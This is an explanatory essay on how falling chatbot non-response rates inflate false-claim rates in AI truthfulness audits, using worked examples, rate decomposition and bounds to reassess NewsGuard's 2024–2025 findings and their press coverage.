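# How changing answer rates distort year-over-year audits of AI truthfulness

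## How a change in the answer rate moves a false-claim rate

An AI chatbot can double its share of false answers from one year to the next while repeating every answer it gave before, if it also begins to answer questions it used to decline. This complicates audits of AI truthfulness, in which researchers put questions or false claims to one or more systems and publish the share of responses that contain a falsehood. If that share has risen when they repeat the audit a month or a year later, the systems may have become less reliable, as readers tend to assume, or they may have stopped declining hard questions. Either explanation is possible in the best-known case, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It found that leading chatbots' false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent while their non-responses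 fell from 31 percent to zero.

### Three outcomes and the rates built on them

Each response in such an audit is correct, states a falsehood, or does neither. A response that does neither, such as a refusal, an "I don't know" or an evasion, is a non-answer (NewsGuard calls it a "non-response"). An abstention is a non-answer that a system gives because of uncertainty rather than policy.

The three shares always add up to 100 percent. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), for instance, eleven chatbots repeated a false claim 20 percent of the time, gave a non-response 5 percent of the time and debunked the claim the other 75 percent. NewsGuard also adds the false claims and non-responses into a "fail rate", which was 25 percent that month.

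Let *C*, *F* and *N* be the correct, false and non-answer shares of all prompts, so that *C* + *F* + *N* = 1.

- *F* is the false-claim rate, and its denominator includes the prompts that the system declined.
- *N* is the non-answer rate.
- *C* is the correct share. Where the prompts contain false claims, it is the debunk rate.
- *a* = 1 − *N* is the answer rate, the share of prompts that get a substantive answer, true or false. Machine learning researchers call it coverage.
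- *e* = *F* / *a* is the error rate among answers, which they call selective risk.

It follows that *F* = *a* × *e*. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gives the same identity for language models and warns that accuracy on answered questions "must always be read together with coverage". The warning also applies to *F*, because if the error rate among answers stays constant and the answer rate rises by a tenth, the false-claim rate rises by a tenth.

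No single one of these rates determines the other two. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about a wide range of entities, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave correct responses 38.80 percent of the time, yet Llama's false share was 30.00 percent and Gemma's was 58.67 percent. The difference lies in the non-answers, which by subtraction made up about 31 percent of Llama's responses and under 3 percent of Gemma's. A low false-claim rate can also come with few correct answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and another that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The first has a false-claim rate of 0.05 percent, against 8 percent for the second, but it correctly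 answers fewer than 5 questions in 100, while the second correctly answers 72.

Current systems differ by this much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0 to 63 percent, and both extremes were ChatGPT models. A user who switches between models from the same developer may therefore see the answer rate change by tens of percentage points, and the false-claim rate change with it.

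### A worked case

Suppose an auditor asks a system the same 100 questions two years in a row. In the first year, the system answers 70 of them, 15 wrongly, and declines the other 30, which are hard. In the second year, it gives the same 70 answers and also answers the 30 hard questions, getting 15 right and 15 wrong.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 70 |
| False | 15 | 30 |
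| Non-answer | 30 | 0 |
| Answer rate, *a* | 70% | 100% |
| Error rate among answers, *e* | 21.4% | 30% |
| False-claim rate, *F* | 15% | 30% |

The false-claim rate has doubled, although no earlier answer has changed. The number of correct answers has also risen by 15, which a headline about false claims would leave out. Whether users are better or worse off depends on how much more harm a falsehood does than a non-answer, which the rates do not measure.

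A system's knowledge limits how well it can avoid making more false claims as it answers more questions. Since every answer is either correct or false, the false-claim rate *F* equals the answer rate *a* minus *C*, the share of questions answered correctly. A system that can get at most 70 of 100 questions right must therefore get at least 30 wrong if it answers all of them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) formalizes this limit for models that spend more computation on a question without gaining new information. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates, *C* is at most (*I* + log 2) / log *m*, where *I* is the information the model's predictions carry about the right answer. The false-claim rate is then at least the answer rate minus this ceiling, so a high answer rate guarantees many false answers when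 the ceiling is low.

### Why the error rate among answers is not a clean repair

Ignoring the non-answers and comparing *e* in the two years only partly removes the distortion. In the worked case, *F* doubles while *e* rises by less than half, from 21.4 to 30 percent, even though the system's old answers are all unchanged.

The newly answered questions are harder than the others, which is why the system had declined them before. It gets half of them wrong, compared with about a fifth of the others, so including them raises the average error rate. This is a selection effect, because *e* covers only the questions the system answers.

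The size of the effect depends on *d*, the share of declined questions that the system would have got wrong if it had answered them. An ordinary audit does not observe *d*. The forced-answer error rate, the share of all prompts that the system would get wrong if it had to answer every one, is *F* + *N* × *d*. This exceeds *e* by *N* × (*d* − *e*). In the worked case, the gap last year was 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.214), or 8.6 percentage points, which accounts for all of the apparent deterioration in *e*. If the system had declined questions at random, *d* would have equaled *e* and the gap would have been zero.

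In experiments that recover the missing answers, *d* is usually well above *e*, though the gap varies widely. Zhang and colleagues had three open models answer questions from three factual benchmarks, then withheld the answers that looked least certain, judging certainty by how far repeated responses to a question agreed in meaning. On average, 84.6 percent of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 31.3 percent of the answers they kept. With a cruder measure of certainty, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, only 59.5 percent of the withheld answers were wrong.

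In Şenol's experiment, by contrast, models mostly declined questions they would have got right. Eleven models took a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They were prompted to rate their own information and decline a question when the average rating fell below 0.90, and they declined 12.3 percent of the questions. When the same models had to answer everything, they got 31.3 percent of the declined questions wrong. That is more than twice their error rate over all questions, 13.1 percent, so they were declining harder questions than average.

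Declined questions are not necessarily harder than answered ones. A system that refuses every question about elections as a matter of policy will refuse many easy ones, and if its developer lifts the policy, *e* could fall with no gain in knowledge. A standard correction to *e* would not work, because the three published shares don't determine the size or direction of the selection effect.

### Splitting a change in two

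Even so, it is useful to know how much of a change in *F* goes with the answer rate and how much with the error rate among answers. Demographers have a standard method for a rate that is the product of two factors. Applied here, it reads:

change in *F* = (average *e* × change in *a*) + (average *a* × change in *e*)

Each average is the midpoint of the two years' values, and the two terms add up exactly to the total change. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, traces the approach to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa and illustrates it with earnings. Mean earnings over all men equal the share of men with earnings multiplied by the mean earnings of those men. In 1980, the gap in mean earnings between all White and all Black men in the United States was $5,857. The method attributes about 75 percent of that gap to the difference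 in mean earnings among earners and about 25 percent to the difference in the share of men who had earnings.

In the worked case, multiplying the 30-point rise in *a* by the average *e* of 25.7 percent gives 7.7 points. Multiplying the 8.6-point rise in *e* by the average *a* of 85 percent gives 7.3 points. Together they make up the 15-point rise.

The midpoint is partly a convention. With *e* held at last year's value, the rise in the answer rate accounts for 6.4 points; with *e* at this year's value, it accounts for 9.0. The 2.6-point difference arises only because both factors changed, and the midpoint method assigns half of it to each. In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) argues that this joint effect should be reported separately because it belongs to neither factor. In Naszodi's data on marriages between people of equal education, the choice of scheme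 could reverse the sign of an effect. Das Gupta defends the midpoint on the grounds that it gives a simpler picture without changing the relative importance of the factors. Researchers still use both methods. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) keeps the joint term in its main analysis and splits it equally in an appendix.

The dispute over which year's *e* to use matters less for a false-claim rate than it might. Because *a* and *e* are never negative, the answer-rate term has the same sign as the change in the answer rate whichever year's *e* we use. The choice can change the size of that term, but not whether it raises or lowers the false-claim rate.

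A more serious limitation is that the first term does not capture the full effect of answering more questions, and the second does not measure how much the system got worse. In the worked case, the method assigns 7.3 points, nearly half the rise, to a higher error rate among answers, even though all 15 additional falsehoods came from questions that the system used to decline. The second term therefore includes the selection effect. Das Gupta cautions that effects computed in this way "do not necessarily imply any causal relationships", and cites Kitagawa's remark that the two factors seldom change independently.

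A different history would produce the same table. Suppose that this year the system answers all 30 formerly declined questions correctly but gives false answers to 15 of the 55 questions it used to answer correctly. In this case the system really has got worse at questions it used to handle, but it again has 70 correct answers and 30 false ones, so every rate and both terms of the decomposition are the same as in the first case.

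An auditor can tell the two histories apart only by tracking each question from one year to the next, which requires using the same prompts in both years. Zhang and colleagues do this when they compare a model before and after training, counting the questions that moved from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from wrong to withheld. An auditor who did the same would find either 15 questions that moved from non-answer to false or 15 that moved from correct to false.

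### What the rates establish without further assumptions

If nothing is known about the declined questions, the forced-answer error rate could be anywhere from *F*, if the system would have got them all right, to *F* + *N*, if it would have got them all wrong. This assumes that forcing the system to answer every question would not change the answers it already gives. The upper limit is the sum that NewsGuard publishes as its fail rate.

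In the worked case, last year's forced-answer error rate was between 15 and 45 percent. This year's is exactly 30 percent, because there are no non-answers left. The published rates are therefore compatible with anything from a 15-point deterioration to a 15-point improvement. Without further assumptions, an auditor could establish a deterioration only if this year's *F* exceeded last year's *F* + *N*, and an improvement only if this year's *F* + *N* were below last year's *F*.

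Statisticians know this as a missing-data problem. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) derives bounds of the same form for surveys with nonresponse. Its example comes from a long-running US study of people born between 1957 and 1964. Of a random sample of 6,812 people, 18.4 percent did not report whether they had a job in 1991. Among those who did, 78.0 percent were employed. If none of the missing people had jobs, the employment rate for the whole sample would be 63.6 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 82.1 percent. The range is as wide as the nonresponse rate, so a larger sample with the same nonresponse rate would not narrow it. Sampling error moved each end by only about one point.

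Horowitz and Manski call their approach "unabashedly conservative", and bounds this wide will often leave a question open. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing people resemble those who responded. Manski (2016) notes in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* that agencies commonly publish single figures by assuming that nonresponse is random after adjusting for known characteristics. Anyone who treats *e* as an estimate for all prompts makes a cruder version of that assumption, with no adjustment. Survey data cannot confirm the assumption, and the amount of missing data does not show how wrong it is. A National Academies review of survey nonresponse cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias.

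A chatbot that has just declined a question will usually offer a best guess if asked for one. This gives auditors an advantage over survey researchers, who can seldom make people respond.

### The same case in reverse

The effects above also work in reverse. If the system in the worked case starts by answering all 100 questions and then begins to decline the 30 hard ones, its false-claim rate halves from 30 to 15 percent, and its error rate among answers falls from 30 to 21.4 percent. Its knowledge has not improved, and it now gives 55 correct answers instead of 70, but its developer could use either measure to announce a large gain in reliability.

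Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random lowers the false-claim rate "without improving a single decision". If the system declined 30 of the 100 questions at random, it would give about 21 false answers and 49 correct ones. *F* would drop by 9 points, but *e* would stay at 30 percent. A fall in *e* is therefore some evidence that a system has chosen well which questions to decline, but it is not evidence that the system knows more.

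Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, lowered the answer rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by changing only the prompt. They gave the model 14,267 factual questions from PopQA, a benchmark that includes many obscure facts. With a plain prompt, it answered 96.5 percent of them and got 52.3 percent of its answers wrong. They then asked it to state its confidence, gave it five principles on truthful and responsible communication, and told it that a correct answer would score +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. The answer rate fell to 56.4 percent and the error rate among answers to 35.5 percent. The false-claim rate, which is the product of these two rates, fell from about 50 percent to about 20 percent.

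The model's knowledge had not improved, although the change would look like remarkable progress in an annual audit. Zong and colleagues also asked for a best guess after each "I don't know", which let them measure the forced-answer error rate under the new prompt. It was 55.0 percent, compared with between 50.5 and 54.0 percent under the plain prompt, by the bounds given above. The model had become better at choosing which questions to answer. By the same figures, it would have got about 80 percent of the questions it declined wrong, though it also held back 19 percent of the correct answers it was able to give. Across all the prompts that Zong and colleagues tried on this model, more declining went with fewer errors among the answers, and the results lay close to a single curve. This is roughly what machine learning researchers call a risk-coverage curve, a plot of *e* at every possible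 answer rate, and a model can move a long way along it without learning anything.

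## NewsGuard's finding that false claims nearly doubled, August 2024 to August 2025

Like the worked case, NewsGuard's comparison has many non-answers in the first year and none in the second. It is harder to interpret because it pools ten chatbots that changed in different ways and were asked different questions each year.

### How the audit works

NewsGuard keeps a catalog of provably false claims circulating online. For each audit, its analysts choose ten of them, on politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands. They put each claim to every chatbot in three ways, following the method in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. In the "innocent user" prompt, they ask neutrally about the claim. In the "leading" prompt, they treat the claim as true and ask for more details. In the "malign actor" prompt, they try to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with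 instructions for getting around its safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts, and ten chatbots produce 300 responses.

The analysts rate each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A debunk refutes the claim or labels it as misinformation. A non-response is a statement such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". A response counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", so a chatbot that repeats a falsehood with a caveat gets the same rating as one that repeats it without a caveat.

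NewsGuard tested the same ten products in both years: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Inflection's Pi, Mistral's Le Chat and You.com's Smart Assistant. Some of the underlying models had changed. ChatGPT, for instance, had moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The claims also changed. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the audits test claims in the month they are spreading, before debunks and reliable reporting have accumulated. This makes the test realistic, but it prevents anyone from following a question from one August to the next to see whether a non-answer became a falsehood. The false-claim rate would also rise if the 2025 claims happened to be harder, even if no chatbot had changed. The choice of month matters a good deal, since the rate was only 20 percent in July 2025.

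Some observers have objected that the leading and malign prompts provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because real users bring assumptions to chatbots and propagandists use chatbots to write their material. That is a fair defense of a stress test, but a third of the prompts ask for misinformation outright and another third presuppose it, so the results do not measure how often chatbots answer ordinary news questions falsely.

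### The overall results

The first-year figures come from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). The last two rows follow from the others.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunk | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate (false claims plus non-responses) | 49% | 35% |
| Answer rate, *a* | 69% | 100% |
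| Error rate among answers, *e* | 26.1% | 35% |

The non-response share fell by 31 points, while the share of false claims rose by 17 and the share of debunks rose by 14. The chatbots therefore both refuted and repeated false claims more often in 2025 than in 2024.

The error rate among answers also rose, but by about a third (from 26 to 35 percent) rather than nearly doubling. Under the midpoint method, the higher answer rate accounts for 9.5 of the 17 points and the higher error rate among answers for the other 7.5. The answer rate accounts for 8.1 points if we hold the error rate at its 2024 value, and 10.9 if we hold it at its 2025 value. Under all three methods, the higher answer rate accounts for roughly half or more of the rise.

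As in the worked case, the remainder includes any effect of answering harder questions. Without assumptions about the declined prompts, the forced-answer error rate in August 2024 could have been anywhere from 18 to 49 percent. The 2025 rate is exactly 35 percent, near the middle of that range. The overall figures are therefore compatible with a large deterioration, a large improvement or no change.

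If the chatbots were no more prone to false answers in 2025 than in 2024, they would have answered about 55 percent of the prompts they declined in 2024 falsely, had they answered them (17 points out of 31). That is about twice their error rate on the prompts they did answer. This seems plausible, since the answers that models withheld were wrong 2.7 times as often as the ones they gave in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and about 2.3 times as often in one by Zong and colleagues.

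Those models, however, withheld answers they were unsure of, while the chatbots of 2024 also had other reasons to decline. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the first English-language report on the audit, attributes the earlier non-responses partly to training that made most chatbots decline most questions about news and politics. Saying they declined "most" such questions must be an exaggeration, since they answered 69 percent of NewsGuard's prompts. A chatbot that declined under such a policy may well have known the claim was false. One that declined because the event came after its training data ended would have had to guess, and a leading prompt would have pushed it toward the wrong guess. With a malign-actor prompt, the alternative to declining was often to write the false story, which depends more on a chatbot's willingness to comply than on its knowledge. NewsGuard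 did not report best guesses for the declined prompts, so the mix of these cases and the share that would have come out false are unknown.

### The results by chatbot

For most of the audit's first year, NewsGuard published only the combined results, saying that false claims were an industry-wide problem. It first published scores for individual chatbots in September 2025, with the August results. The Decoder, a German technology news site, gives the false-claim rates for most of them: 56.67 percent for Pi, 46.67 for Perplexity, 40 each for ChatGPT and Meta, 36.67 each for Copilot and Mistral, 16.67 for Gemini and 10 for Claude. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less* adds Grok and You.com, at 33 percent each. With 30 prompts per chatbot, these rates correspond to 105 false responses out of 300, or exactly 35 percent.

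Press accounts also give the 2024 rates for four of the chatbots. Subtracting those four from the total gives a combined figure for the other six. The 2024 totals below are approximate because NewsGuard rounded its percentages.

| False responses | August 2024 | August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 of 30 | 14 of 30 | +14 |
| Gemini | 2 of 30 | 5 of 30 | +3 |
| Claude | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 |
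| Mistral's Le Chat | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0 |
| The other six together | about 38 of 180 | 72 of 180 | about +34 |
| All ten | about 54 of 300 | 105 of 300 | about +51 |

Perplexity is the clearest case of a chatbot that did worse. It answered every prompt in both years, so its answer rate cannot explain any of the change. With no non-answers, its forced-answer error rate is also known exactly and needs no bounds. That rate rose from zero in August 2024, when Perplexity debunked the false claim in all 30 responses, to 46.67 percent in August 2025. Each claim came with only three prompts, so the 14 false responses in 2025 must involve at least five of the ten claims, and one unlucky topic cannot account for them. The 2025 claims may still have been harder for Perplexity than the 2024 ones. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, Desmarais's article for Euronews, notes that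 NewsGuard's report gives no explanation for the decline beyond mentioning users' complaints on Reddit.

Claude's false-claim rate stayed at 10 percent and Mistral's at 36.67 percent. If either model declined any prompts in 2024, its answer rate rose in 2025, so its error rate among answers must have fallen. If it declined none, none of these rates changed. Either way, its forced-answer error rate was no higher in 2025 than in 2024. The Decoder writes that Mistral's model "showed no improvement", which is true of its false-claim rate but may not be true of its debunk rate.

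Gemini's increase from about 7 to 17 percent comes from three additional false responses. If Gemini had at least three non-responses in 2024, the increase could have occurred without any change in the model's knowledge.

Calculating the bounds for any other chatbot requires its own 2024 non-response rate. NewsGuard's announcements give only the combined rate for all ten chatbots, but its full report includes a chart of non-answers by chatbot. Pluimers (2025) reproduces the chart in a blog post about the audit, *August 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, and points out that the rate fell to zero for every system tested.

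Each of these scores is based on 30 prompts, so one response changes a chatbot's rate by 3.3 percentage points. NewsGuard said that after a year of audits its data on individual companies was "robust enough to draw conclusions". A year of monthly audits would supply several hundred prompts for each chatbot, but the published year-over-year comparison uses only the two Augusts. The gap between Claude's 3 false responses and Pi's 17 is large enough to conclude that Claude repeated fewer of these claims, but Gemini's three additional false responses are too few to support much of a conclusion.

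### Separating Perplexity from the other nine

Perplexity's scores also help refine the overall decomposition. Perplexity answered every prompt in 2024, so all of the roughly 93 non-responses that year came from the other nine chatbots. The results for those nine look rather different from the results for all ten.

| | All ten | Without Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| False-claim rate | 18% → 35% | 20% → 33.7% |
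| Answer rate | 69% → 100% | 65.6% → 100% |
| Error rate among answers | 26.1% → 35% | 30.5% → 33.7% |
| Part of the rise that goes with answering more | 9.5 of 17 points | 11.1 of 13.7 points |
| Share of 2024 non-responses that would have had to be false for no change | 55% | 40% |

For the nine, the error rate among answers rose by only about 3 points, and about four fifths of the rise in false claims corresponds to the higher answer rate. Their forced-answer error rate would have stayed the same if answering the prompts they declined had produced falsehoods 40 percent of the time. That is only about 1.3 times their error rate on the prompts they answered, so this condition is much easier to meet than the one for all ten.

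Leaving out Perplexity, the chatbot with the sharpest known decline, helps locate the higher error rate, but presenting the result as the overall figure would make the industry look better than it is. Of the 17-point rise across all 300 responses, about 10 points come from the other nine chatbots answering more often, 4.7 points from Perplexity, and 2.4 points from a higher error rate among the nine chatbots' answers. Some or all of those 2.4 points could be a selection effect.

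The average for the nine hides differences among them. Claude and Mistral added no falsehoods and Gemini added three, so the other six account for about 34 of the 37 additional ones. If those six had given two thirds of the 93 non-responses, in proportion to their number, they would have declined 62 prompts. About 55 percent of those prompts would have had to produce false answers, if answered, for the six to have become no worse over the year. If the six had given nearly all of the 93, the figure would be below 40 percent. One or two of the six may quite possibly have declined seriously, which we could not detect from the combined figures.

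Pooling the answers also gives more weight in 2025 to chatbots that often declined in 2024. A chatbot that declined half of its prompts in 2024 contributed 15 answers to the combined error rate that year and 30 in 2025, so its mistakes count for more in the second year even if it is exactly as accurate as before. Perplexity supplied 30 of about 207 answers in 2024, all of them correct, but only 30 of 300 in 2025. The combined error rate among answers can therefore rise because the chatbots that used to decline most are the less accurate ones.

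### NewsGuard's explanation: web search

NewsGuard calls the increase in false claims "a structural tradeoff". It says that as the chatbots adopted real-time web search, they stopped declining questions and began to draw on "a polluted online information ecosystem", where they treat unreliable sources as credible. It adds that Russian disinformation operations and others have deliberately seeded some of this material through little-read websites, social media posts and AI-generated content farms.

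McKenzie Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, described the change to Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer in *Trusting chatbots for news?*. Sadeghi recalled that a chatbot asked about an election or the assassination attempt on Donald Trump would once have replied that its training had ended in June 2024. Now almost all the leading chatbots search the web, including social media. Well before the August comparison, NewsGuard had warned in its *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) that chatbots with search were prone to citing unreliable sources with trustworthy-sounding names.

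One of the August 2025 claims shows how this can happen. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spread a story that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. According to Desmarais, the story relied on a fake news report imitating the Romanian outlet Digi24 and on AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then began citing Pravda's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

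Such stories do well in what researchers call data voids, topics that almost no one but propagandists has written about. A search then returns mostly the false version, and a chatbot that doesn't decline to answer will summarize it. Legitimate publishers may have made the problem worse, since NewsGuard found in 2024 that 67 percent of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access their content.

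Some of the falsehoods, however, come from reputable sources. In June 2025, six of eleven chatbots told NewsGuard that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, trace this claim to misread flight-tracking data. The Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had also reported the claim, and NewsGuard gives News.com.au its top trust score of 100. A chatbot that consulted only reputable outlets could have made the same mistake, because no correction was prominent yet.

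These cases show that web search can lead a chatbot to a falsehood, but not that search raised the overall rate of false claims. The debunk rate also rose by 14 points that year, and search is an obvious possible cause, since a chatbot can hardly refute a false story about an event that happened after its training data ends. Axios likewise reported that more answering and web access made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts while amplifying misinformation on others. Perplexity has based its answers on web searches since its launch in 2022. It had search both when it debunked everything and when it repeated 14 falsehoods, so adopting search cannot explain the change in its results. The web may have become more polluted, but that is a separate hypothesis, and polluted sources were not new in 2025. In an audit before the monthly series began, NewsGuard found the ten leading models repeating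 Russian disinformation a third of the time and citing fake local news sites as authorities.

Developers made their chatbots more willing to answer at the same time as they connected them to the web. An auditor could separate the effects of these changes by giving the same model the same prompts with search on and off, and by asking for a best guess whenever it declined to answer. NewsGuard tested a different set of products on a different set of claims in each August audit, so the results don't show how much either change contributed to the rise.

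In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results handled false narratives from foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries did worse. A person who gets a non-answer from a chatbot may well turn to a search engine and find the same polluted results, with no help sorting them. The test does not show whether chatbots do better with search than without it. When NewsGuard (2026) put the false-claim rate at 28.79 percent in May 2026, it again cited responsiveness and real-time search as the explanation.

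NewsGuard does not want chatbots to go back to declining to answer. In its full report, quoted by The Decoder, it says that the old strategy of refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark". It also scores a non-response as a failure, which is open to dispute. But if the safety of 2024 was partly an illusion, so was that year's low false-claim rate of 18 percent, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring how much worse the chatbots have become.

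### Two meanings of "fail rate"

NewsGuard's (2025) press release announcing the results contradicts itself. Its subheading says that the "average fail rate doubles", but further down it reports that a "broader fail rate", which includes refusals to answer, fell from 49 percent to 35 percent. Until then, NewsGuard had used "fail rate" to mean the broader rate. The August 2024 edition described the 49 percent as an improvement on the previous month's "59% fail score", and the July 2025 edition, published only two weeks before the anniversary report, again led with the change in that rate. If the anniversary report had done the same, it would have led with a 14-point improvement.

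The two meanings are easy to confuse because both rates were 35 percent in August 2025, when there were no non-responses and false claims were the only failures. In August 2024, the false-claim rate was 18 percent, while the failure rate, which also counts non-responses, was 49 percent. The chatbots therefore got worse by the first measure and better by the second.

NewsGuard discounts the improvement, saying that the broader rate was higher in 2024 only because the chatbots then "cautiously refused to assert that they knew the answer". This is a reasonable point, but the same refusals also held down the false-claim rate in 2024, so they are as much a reason to distrust the rise from 18 to 35 percent as the fall from 49 to 35 percent. In its summary, NewsGuard also says that the industry's promises of safer and more reliable systems "have not translated into real-world progress", which is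 hard to reconcile with a debunk rate that rose from 51 to 65 percent.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it licenses its data to AI developers and sells them services for reducing misinformation, as it noted when it launched the monthly audit (NewsGuard, 2024). That is no reason to doubt the counts, and NewsGuard published the non-response figures that let outsiders qualify its headline.

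### How the press reported it

Most of the press coverage mentioned that the chatbots had stopped declining questions, but fewer accounts gave the size of the change. The Decoder's account is the fullest, reporting that non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero and noting in a caption that debunk rates improved. Notebookcheck also gives the 31 percent figure, but it wrongly suggests that falsehoods rose at every chatbot except Claude. Mistral's rate was also unchanged. The legal research blog beSpacific reprinted NewsGuard's newsletter as *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which includes both figures and NewsGuard's statement that answering everything was "a key factor" in the increase.

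Axios reports that the chatbots answered every prompt in 2025 and had been more cautious the year before, but it omits the 2024 non-response rate of 31 percent. Readers therefore can't tell how much the answer rate rose or calculate the 2024 error rate among answers. Desmarais's Euronews article likewise says that the chatbots no longer refuse to answer, but gives neither the non-response rate nor the overall false-claim rate for 2024. Its headline also says "1 in 3 AI answers are false", which applies a result from prompts built around false claims to AI answers in general.

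Oppenheimer quotes Sadeghi on the chatbots' aversion to saying "I don't know", again without the figure, and presents the 18 and 35 percent as averages over two whole years, though each is the result for a single month. Pluimers reproduces the non-answer chart but treats the fall to zero as separate good news. Pluimers also takes the rise in false claims as confirmation that AI models are in a "downward quality spiral" from training on their own output, an idea the audit doesn't test.

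The shortest version of the finding, and the one with the least context, is a machine-written summary in the AI incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The summary in *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) reports the rise from 18 to 35 percent and attributes it to unreliable sources, but does not mention non-responses. It also puts the false-claim rate of the leading chatbots at "up to 40%", although Perplexity and Pi both exceeded that.

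## The NewsGuard audits month by month, 2024 to 2026

NewsGuard's two August results come from a series of monthly audits that it began in July 2024. Its co-chief executive Steven Brill called the audits "a critical, standardized benchmark" for measuring progress, according to IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*. By August 2025, NewsGuard had published all three shares for eleven monthly editions, starting with the first (NewsGuard, 2024). The last column below is calculated from the others. The shares are rounded, so some rows add up to 99 or 101.

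| Edition | Chatbots | False claim | Non-response | Debunk | Error rate among answers, *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 10 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 10 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 11 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
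| April 2025 | 11 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Non-responses fell fairly steadily, from about 30 percent in the summer of 2024 to about 20 percent for the rest of that year, to 11 to 13 percent from March to June 2025, and finally to zero. The error rate among answers has no clear trend. It was between 31 and 35 percent in six of the eleven editions, but spiked to 51 percent in December 2024 and fell to 23 percent in September 2024 and 21 percent in July 2025.

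Monthly changes in the false-claim rate often did not correspond to drops in non-responses, though they should have if chatbots were mostly replacing non-responses with false claims. Between August and September 2024, non-responses fell by 11 points while false claims stayed at 18 percent, so debunks rose by 11 points. False claims rose somewhat in both NewsGuard's October and November 2024 editions, then jumped by 14 points in December, when chatbots declined to answer slightly more often than in November. NewsGuard's December 2024 edition (2025) called this "a strong decline in performance" but gave no reason for it.

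Averages over several editions are steadier than single months. The table compares the six editions of 2024 with the five of 2025.

| Average of the editions | July–December 2024 | March–August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 26.3% | 28.5% | +2.2 points |
| Non-response | 23.6% | 8.1% | −15.5 points |
| Debunk | 50.1% | 63.4% | +13.3 points |

An increase in debunks accounted for about six sevenths of the fall in non-responses, and an increase in false claims accounted for the rest. In the August-to-August comparison, false claims accounted for more than half. By the midpoint method, the higher answer rate raised the average false-claim rate by about 5 points, while a lower error rate among answers lowered it by about 3.

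### How much the starting month matters

Only two pairs of editions are exactly a year apart, and their false-claim rates moved in opposite directions.

| | July 2024 to July 2025 | August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 30% → 20% | 18% → 35% |
| Non-response | 29% → 5% | 31% → 0% |
| Debunk | 41% → 75% | 51% → 65% |
| Error rate among answers | 42% → 21% | 26% → 35% |

In the July comparison, false claims fell by a third and the error rate among answers halved, even though the chatbots answered far more often. The improvement holds whatever the chatbots would have said to the prompts they declined. If they had answered every prompt, they would have got at least 30 percent wrong in July 2024 and at most 25 percent wrong in July 2025. By the same test, the August figures do not establish a change in either direction.

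NewsGuard used August because it was the latest month available when it published the anniversary report on September 4, 2025. The series began in July 2024, so the July 2025 edition completed its first year, but NewsGuard compared that month's result with June's rather than with July 2024's. If it had compared the two Julys, it could have run a headline saying that false claims had fallen by a third in a year.

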